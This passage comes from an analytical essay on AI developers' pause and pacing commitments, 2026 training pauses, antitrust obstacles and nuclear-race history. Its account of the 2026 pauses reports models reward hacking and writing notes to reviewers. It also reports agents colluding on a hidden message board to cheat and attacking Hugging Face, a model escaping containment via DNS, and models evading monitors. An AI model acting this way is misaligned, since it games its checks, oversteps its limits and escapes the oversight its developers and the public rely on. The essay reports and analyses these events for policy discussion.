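Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix on competitors. Its promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
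| It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is level, ahead or close behind | No delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

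Anthropic has promised to spend its lead on safety when it is ahead, but the promise applies only if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close. Anthropic would rarely have that evidence, because its nearest American rival is probably only about a month behind and companies often keep their best models secret.

Anthropic's promise also ends before its lead is gone, because it applies only while the lead is "significant". If Anthropic decided that two months was no longer significant, a five-month lead would commit it to a delay of at most three months. Keeping some lead in reserve is sensible, as the *AI 2040* roadmap argues, but Anthropic hasn't said how much it would keep and could decide after the pause had begun.

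Anthropic has promised to be at least as careful as its competitors, but only if every competitor at or near this level is careful, so a single careless one cancels the promise. In the case that matters most, a close race against a careless rival, Anthropic has promised only to think seriously about pausing. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but every company has that freedom.

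Under the new policy, Anthropic has a reason to believe that its rivals are close, whereas the old one gave it a reason to deny that its models were dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, normally decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which provides some protection against the new incentive.

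Anthropic has revised the threshold as well. In version 3.0, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress as a whole becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Progress here is multiplicative, so if "effective" computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, twice the progress means 81-fold growth, not 18-fold.

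The July revision also clarified that a large contribution from AI isn't enough by itself to cross the threshold. If AI made research much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace of progress stayed the same, perhaps because the supply of chips grew more slowly, Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed on grounds of speed. This rule is reasonable for detecting runaway progress but is a poor test of whether people still understand the work.

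Anthropic may be getting close to the threshold. In September, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (Amodei, 2026). If he meant twice as fast, one of the promise's main requirements is already met, and whether the promise applies depends mostly on Anthropic's lead.

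Amodei has also made a promise that doesn't depend on rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise adds less to the policy than it seems to, because its condition is very unlikely to be met. A company can believe that safe AI is possible while having no idea how to make its own next model safe.

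### What has OpenAI promised?

OpenAI made the most unusual promise in its Charter, published in April 2018. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The promise would typically apply if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

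This promise applies when OpenAI is behind, so it is more useful to a leader than most promises. If OpenAI were one month behind a careful leader and the next developer were six months behind, OpenAI's withdrawal would give the leader six months to spend on safety instead of one. OpenAI would also add its staff and computers to the leader's safety work.

However, OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and it can avoid the question by believing that it will get there first. The clause also gives little guidance for a race in which several companies are level. It seems written for a case where one project pulls ahead, which was easier to picture in 2018.

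The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt in development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability before OpenAI has specified safeguards for it. For AI that improves itself, one trigger is a research agent better than any human scientist. Another is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This second trigger comes late, because after three months at five times the 2024 pace, the company would already have made 15 months of ordinary progress.

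OpenAI may loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's appendix, where the promise to delay simply lapses. But staying more protective than a reckless developer isn't difficult, and OpenAI would judge for itself how much risk it was adding.

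### How do the promises compare?

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards. In the first version, from May 2024, the company said it would pause development or deployment, or add other protections, if a model approached one of these levels before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025, it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can greatly speed up AI research.

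| Promise | Trigger | Who decides | How it depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A model that can automate AI research, with no rival close | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Lapses when the lead is no longer significant |
| OpenAI's Charter | A careful rival close to AGI first | OpenAI | Applies only if a rival is in front |
| OpenAI's framework | Critical capability without safeguards | Chief executive or his delegate, with oversight from the safety committee | OpenAI may loosen its requirements if a rival is careless |
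| Google DeepMind's framework | A critical capability level without adequate safeguards | Internal governance bodies | Adoption may depend on what others do |

Outsiders can do little to enforce any of these promises. Anthropic commissions a yearly third-party review, but the review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it made good decisions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, a trivial amount for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. Anthropic also uses a separate document to comply with such laws, so SB 53 doesn't necessarily cover its Responsible Scaling Policy.

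Companies can also rewrite their promises. Anthropic's board can change its policy after consulting the trust, and the company issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Most of the changes after version 3.0 were small, and some made the policy stricter. But a promise the board can change within a few weeks isn't much of a constraint during a pause of several months.

### Promises to slow down if others do

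Anthropic said in a June 2026 statement by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic gave few details of how this would work, although it mentioned agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the statement was "a genuine call to slow down".

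His suspicion is understandable, because a promise to stop only if everyone else does requires nothing of a developer until the others agree. But such promises can still be useful. If every leading developer made the same one and could check on the others, they could all stop on the same day, without anyone having to go first.

Checking is therefore the most important missing part. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, whether or not its rivals did the same. By the end of November, the company was working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Rivals can't tell from a company's products whether it has stopped a training run, but evaluators inside the company could confirm that it had.

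In the petition "Pacing the Frontier", AI employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They signed as individuals, so the petition doesn't commit their employers to anything.

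In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for an industry-wide slowdown in an essay, *An Alien Mind*. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, summarized his position as saying that no developer should keep scaling at maximum speed, and noted that OpenAI had published its figures on agent use the same day. The essay is striking because it comes from OpenAI's head of research, but it is much weaker than a commitment by the company.

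A few days later, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). He then said publicly that shifting focus to safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

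Agreeing on what to do has been harder. Altman later described to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it difficult to get every developer to accept the same one. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knows what pacing means. He argued that policymakers will hurriedly adopt a flawed version unless supporters of pacing work out how to define and enforce it.

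One disagreement is over what to limit. Amodei prefers to block the training or use of more capable models until their safeguards are good enough, because this rewards companies for making AI safer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers to limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than safety, and Anthropic's own trouble with its thresholds suggests that this advantage is large. But a limit on computing power would slow careful and careless companies equally.

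### Could competitors legally agree to pause?

American antitrust law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay releasing AI models would restrict what customers could buy. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Even OpenAI's Charter could raise antitrust problems, because it provides for agreements under which OpenAI would stop competing with another company.

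A good motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to hold back equipment for controlling pollution, and they settled without admitting it. A pause on AI would have a better purpose, but it would also be an agreement between competitors to delay a technology.

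A pause could still be legal. Courts often accept joint safety standards, and a short agreement about one dangerous kind of training would be easier to defend than a general halt. But customers and smaller competitors could sue for three times their losses, so a company's lawyers might object even if the company would probably win.

Companies have several ways to avoid this antitrust problem. One company can pause on its own and say so publicly, and others can follow without making an agreement. Companies can also jointly lobby for a law that makes all of them slow down, since antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to the government. The Justice Department can tell them beforehand whether it would object to a particular plan. The Defense Production Act, which the President uses in *AI 2027* to take over companies' computing power, also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims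 when they follow certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved.

### How much time would an American agreement buy?

An agreement could give the leader much more time. A leader acting alone has no time to spend if it is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and keeps a month in reserve. If every American developer that could overtake it also stopped, it could instead spend its lead over China, which is six or seven months. With the same reserve, it could pause for five or six months, or work at half speed for ten to twelve. Lifland and colleagues point out that China might slow down too, because its companies would have less to copy.

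Not every company would have the longer lead, however. A complete stop at the start of September would have left every American developer except Anthropic and OpenAI behind those two and a Chinese company. The other American developers would be more likely to accept a limit on capability, which would let them continue until they caught up with the leaders. But the leaders would then give up their advantage over American competitors and some of their lead over China.

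Six months is also less than Amodei wants. In September, he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. A national lead of six or seven months is too short for that unless China also slows down. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and that an agreement with China is therefore probably essential. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

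### What have governments added?

As of early December 2026, the American government had not required anyone to slow down. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could help verify a slowdown, but hiring them doesn't commit a company to slowing down.

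Amodei's November essay proposed a law that would go further. The government could block dangerous models, including those that a company uses only internally. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that such a waiting period, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, though he considers this very uncertain. He generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model.

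When Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run, it said it would try a 14-day version itself. Lifland's model suggests that this would delay full automation by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Two weeks is a large part of a one-month lead, so Anthropic may not be able to delay much longer than that while its rivals do nothing similar. In its October roadmap, Anthropic also planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

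The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. A legal limit would largely solve the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing with one another to slow down. It would also bind careless American developers, which no company's promise can do.

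But the draft has only one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

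## What happened when leading developers held back in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed or stopped part of their work several times in 2026. Neither stopped all capability work, so nobody has yet tried the full plan. But their decisions show how much a leading company will give up for safety while its rivals are close, and how much it can get done during a slowdown or pause.

### Anthropic in the spring

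In February, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning (RL) when staff noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing the task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that didn't mention one. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught these habits, and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

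In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it was so good at finding security flaws. It had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026). On 7 April, Anthropic gave it to a small group of partners so that software makers could start fixing their products before other models had the same skills. The news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic had announced no plans to sell the model. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's own researchers kept using Mythos Preview, so the restriction limited only its sales.

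Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month, though the freeze did not cover training itself. An RL environment is a practice task plus the software that scores the model's attempts. Anthropic was producing these environments faster than it could check them, and it had found that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, staff rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Flagged environments went back into use only after they were fixed.

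The same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved temporarily from pretraining or RL to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. A company planning a longer pause could benefit from this rule, because criteria set in advance make it harder to declare the work finished when a competitor releases something impressive.

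Anthropic later ran an experiment that suggests the checks were worthwhile. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated company systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved far less badly. This is good evidence that faulty environments are dangerous, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the month-long freeze. Anthropic also admits that staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use.

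### OpenAI in the summer

OpenAI's first slowdown followed an accident. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 of its AI agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on a hacking test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has since deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the attack.

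Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided case by case what else could safely resume.

In August, OpenAI concluded from testing that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might have "critical" cyber capability. Roughly, this means that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the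 release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold at that point and restarted on 28 August. If OpenAI stopped that run as soon as the attack on Hugging Face ended, the run was delayed by about six and a half weeks. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

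OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and from each other, and to monitor far more of its models' activity. Its monitoring had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. The new monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers, so if that activity used 40 percent of OpenAI's total, monitoring would take another 8 percent.

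Monitoring, unlike a pause, keeps slowing OpenAI down after training resumes. If it made research 8 percent slower, the company would lose about a month of progress a year relative to a rival that didn't monitor its models, twice as much as it could have lost in the two-week pause. The real effect is probably smaller, since research doesn't slow down in exact proportion to computing power.

OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but those losses are hard to measure in dollars. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

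On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra had critical cyber capability but that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the July attack, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, tried this 56 percent of the time when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although Astra might have behaved well because it recognised the test.

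OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning, and promised wider access within days. Astra was safer on some measures, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that it was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI ended the delay despite calling this decline serious and saying it still had to strengthen its monitoring.

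### OpenAI stops again

The new defences failed within weeks. On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. The rules OpenAI had announced in August required staff to pause any activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

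In the broadest halt of the year, which lasted 11 days, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It announced the halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports, but didn't tell the public until 23 October. It did not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned to start a fresh run with better alignment.

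Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had blocked internet access during training. The company also had its strongest models attack the new defences. They found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. That is a good use of a pause, because the company finds weaknesses before an uncontrolled model does. But these weaknesses remained after OpenAI had spent much of the summer strengthening the systems, so the second attempt probably did not find everything. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

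### Anthropic in August and November

Anthropic also had accidents. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A few days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in another test.

Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests too. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block escape attempts. By the end of August, most RL was running again, but some environments were still waiting for human review or a better version of the system. In the spring, Anthropic had worked hard on its own security but paid too little attention to tests run by other organisations, where the three July incidents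 happened.

Anthropic postponed pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. No accident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to safety work. It kept selling its existing models.

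*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay makes every later Anthropic model six weeks late, the company will give up more than its likely lead over its nearest American rival. A six-week halt in research would cost about $13 billion, on the same assumptions that earlier put the cost of a three-month halt at $26 billion. The true cost should be lower, because Anthropic has delayed only one stage of training and can use the time to improve its plans for the run.

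Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, eleven days after a stock market listing that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A pause does a company the least financial harm just after it has raised money, so the timing may not be a coincidence, and the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do when it needed new investment.

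### Did either company lose its place?

Because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI had the best model on sale until June. But Anthropic had continued its research, and it then took the lead with Claude Fable 5.

OpenAI's position in the summer is less clear, because it may have had a better model in-house than Fable 5. During the slowdown, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which still trailed both companies. Anthropic, Meta and Google then announced updates to their leading models the week Astra came out. Anthropic's was Claude Fable 5.1, which went on sale on 1 September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

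OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI was clearly still in the top group. It may even have taken business from Anthropic, whose growth slowed that quarter.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic suffered a lasting loss of position visible in its released models. One reason is that their slowdowns overlapped. When both companies lose a few weeks in the same summer, neither gains much on the other, and only Google, Meta and the Chinese developers benefit. The stops were also partial, and most were shorter than even a one-month lead.

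The effects of a research delay can also take months to appear. OpenAI's longest hold affected large RL runs for future versions of Astra, not the version it released in September. Anthropic's November delay affects a model that wouldn't have been on sale yet anyway. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described the company as at the forefront of AI development when it announced the delay, so the delay may become the best test so far of what a leader loses by holding back. The result won't be known until well into 2027.

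### Do the pauses prove that restraint is possible?

These cases show that competition does not make every slowdown impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some valuable work in the summer while both were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The decision to withhold Mythos Preview is consistent with the claim about revenue, but the claim about Anthropic's lead is harder to check because nobody knows where the company would have been without the delays.

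Some people credited "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter from AI employees, with the summer pauses. An AI commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wondered whether the pauses were a success for the letter, but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". The letter can't have been the only cause, since it was a reaction to the summer's accidents and OpenAI had stopped its riskiest runs immediately after the attack on Hugging Face.

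A written policy may have had more influence on OpenAI. Its Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards for a model with critical capability, and OpenAI applied this requirement even when it simply couldn't rule that capability out. But it interpreted the requirement fairly narrowly. Work with Astra could continue wherever it met the new security rules, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

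Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. The DNS escape less than three weeks later supports his second point, because the monitoring system detected the escape but couldn't stop it.

Adler's point about verification is also strong. Anthropic disclosed its February rollback and April freeze only at the end of August, so neither decision had any value as a signal at the time. OpenAI took three weeks to announce that it had resumed training in October. Outsiders did investigate the July attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI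 had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They studied what the agents had done and had no power to decide whether training was safe to resume.

Other critics objected that the companies were still building more capable systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* observed that both companies were taking precautions, "but neither is stopping". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, thought keeping people in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause". He wanted governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems immediately, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. If he is right about the danger, a few weeks of better security are nowhere near enough, though they could still be worth having as long as nobody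 mistakes them for a solution.

Accidents forced OpenAI's first response in July, its September halt and Anthropic's August pause, but they explain the other decisions less well. Anthropic's spring decisions came before its July incidents, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of its own tests, and Anthropic says that no incident led to the November delay. The accidents may have made the decision to delay easier, since by then the whole industry was discussing how to slow down.

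The companies also faced pressure not to slow down. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, although another told Axios that the company's warnings were credible. TechSpot reported that Sam Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

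### How close were these to a planned pause?

Each 2026 decision had something in common with the planned pause, in which a company stops at the threshold and spends months deciding whether to trust its system.

| Decision | What it had in common with the plan | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three-day rollback | Staff noticed bad behaviour and gave up progress to remove it | Training then continued as before |
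| Mythos Preview withheld | A company that was probably in front kept back its best model | Research continued, so the lead may have grown |
| Anthropic's environment freeze and staff moves | Capability staff did safety work until they met set criteria | Training of more capable models continued |
| OpenAI's summer slowdown | A warning about capability led to stricter safeguards | Much training continued, and OpenAI may not have been in front |
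| Anthropic's August pause | Risky training stopped until there were better safeguards | It affected only the higher-risk environments |
| OpenAI's September halt | Most work with its strongest models stopped | It lasted 11 days and was mainly about containment |
| Anthropic's November delay | The company chose it in advance and moved staff to safety | It postpones one training run and has no halt in other capability research |

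No company has yet chosen a broad halt before anything had gone wrong. OpenAI's September halt came closest in how much it stopped, and Anthropic's November delay came closest in how the company decided on it.

The summer also showed that it may be hard to recognise when to pause. OpenAI's tests revealed Astra's hacking skills before release, which is how a planned pause should start. But according to Forlini, OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for one another for months on a message board that employees didn't know about. A company could therefore test its newest model's abilities well and still not notice how its models are already behaving.

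Most of the work done during these stops was also easier to judge than the work a planned pause would require. Engineers can test whether a model can reach the internet and repair a faulty training task. A company deciding on a handoff would have to find out whether a system was trustworthy in situations that nobody could test. The 2026 work is useful preparation because the company would need good containment while it investigated, but containment alone wouldn't show whether the system was trustworthy.

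Each day of a halt would also give up more progress once AI had sped up research near human level. A company willing to stop for 11 days in 2026 might not be willing to then, although it would have much more reason to fear continuing.

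## What do earlier technologies and earlier AI releases show?

Nobody knows yet what disadvantages the pauses of 2026 will bring. Historians know how older cases ended, and often know both how far ahead the leader was and how far ahead it thought it was. But none of the technologies in those cases could take over its own development, so the cases are better evidence of how leaders behave than of what a pause near human-level AI would achieve.

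### Germany's missing bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began out of fear of Germany. The scientists who lobbied for it thought the Germans might be ahead (Alex Wellerstein, 2015, *When bad history meets bad journalism*). By the end of 1942, the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, though they carried on with small-scale research (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Race for the Bomb*). One reason they failed, the historian Wellerstein writes in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen* (2016), is that they never feared an Allied bomb the way the Allies feared a German one.

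In late 1944, the Americans learned that Germany was years behind them in developing an atomic bomb. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how an intelligence team entered Strasbourg on 25 November and found the papers of several German physicists. The Germans had only recently begun serious work on a reactor, while the Americans had been running one since December 1942. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, thought the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told General Eisenhower's chief of staff that the army could take another two years to win the war without having to face a German bomb.

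The United States had feared it was behind Germany, but learned within a few weeks that it was years ahead. It did not slow down, and it tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, did stop. He had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb, so he asked to leave once it was clear that Hitler wouldn't have one, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In an extract from his memoir, published as *Rotblat Account*, he gives the reasons he heard from colleagues who stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms at all and were happy to let others decide how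 to use their work. (He was writing 40 years later, so his account of other people's motives may not be entirely reliable.)

Rotblat's departure could not influence anybody because the head of security at Los Alamos made him keep his reasons secret. Rotblat instead told people that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

The project's purpose had also changed. Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, describes a gradual shift from deterring Germany to attacking Japan. Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarking at dinner in March 1944 that the real point of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

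The Manhattan Project continued after Germany had dropped out of the race, which is discouraging for anyone who expects a company to slow down once it knows it is well ahead. Fear of a rival can start a project that then continues for other reasons. But the comparison is imperfect. The Americans were still at war with Japan in 1944, and a pause would not have made the bomb any safer for them, whereas an AI developer that paused would be trying to make its own system work as intended.

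### How long did America think its lead would last?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. American intelligence had expected the Soviets to take about twice as long. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts, and the last column of the table gives the time that actually remained before the test.

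| Date of forecast | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb | Time actually left |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 34 months |
| December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | 20 months |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 14 months |
| 24 August 1949 | The same | 5 days |

The forecasts got worse as the analysts did more work. The analysts had very little direct evidence, and the July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, said that the project's exact status was impossible to determine. They relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and on how long each step had taken the Americans.

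Better evidence was available. From late 1946, an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced only three to five tons of calcium a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was extracting uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts noted this, but concluded that the Soviet Union couldn't be producing uranium on that scale because it didn't have enough ore.

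The National Security Archive reports that the CIA's director later argued the forecast had been wrong by only a "few months". That is roughly true of the earliest date the analysts gave, mid-1950, but the date they thought most likely was wrong by nearly four years.

An error of this size would ruin a plan to spend a lead. Suppose an American planner in 1945 had expected an eight-year lead and cautiously decided to use only half of it. The Soviet Union would have caught up just as those four years ended.

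Houghton adds that overconfidence made the error harder to correct. The United States had built a good atomic intelligence service during the war, but largely dismantled it afterwards and was slow to rebuild it, because officials assumed they had years to spare. The weakened service then produced more reassuring forecasts, which made rebuilding it seem less urgent. An AI company confident of its lead might similarly put little effort into checking it. But there is no simple correction, since the Americans had made the opposite mistake about Germany a few years earlier.

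### What did the spies contribute?

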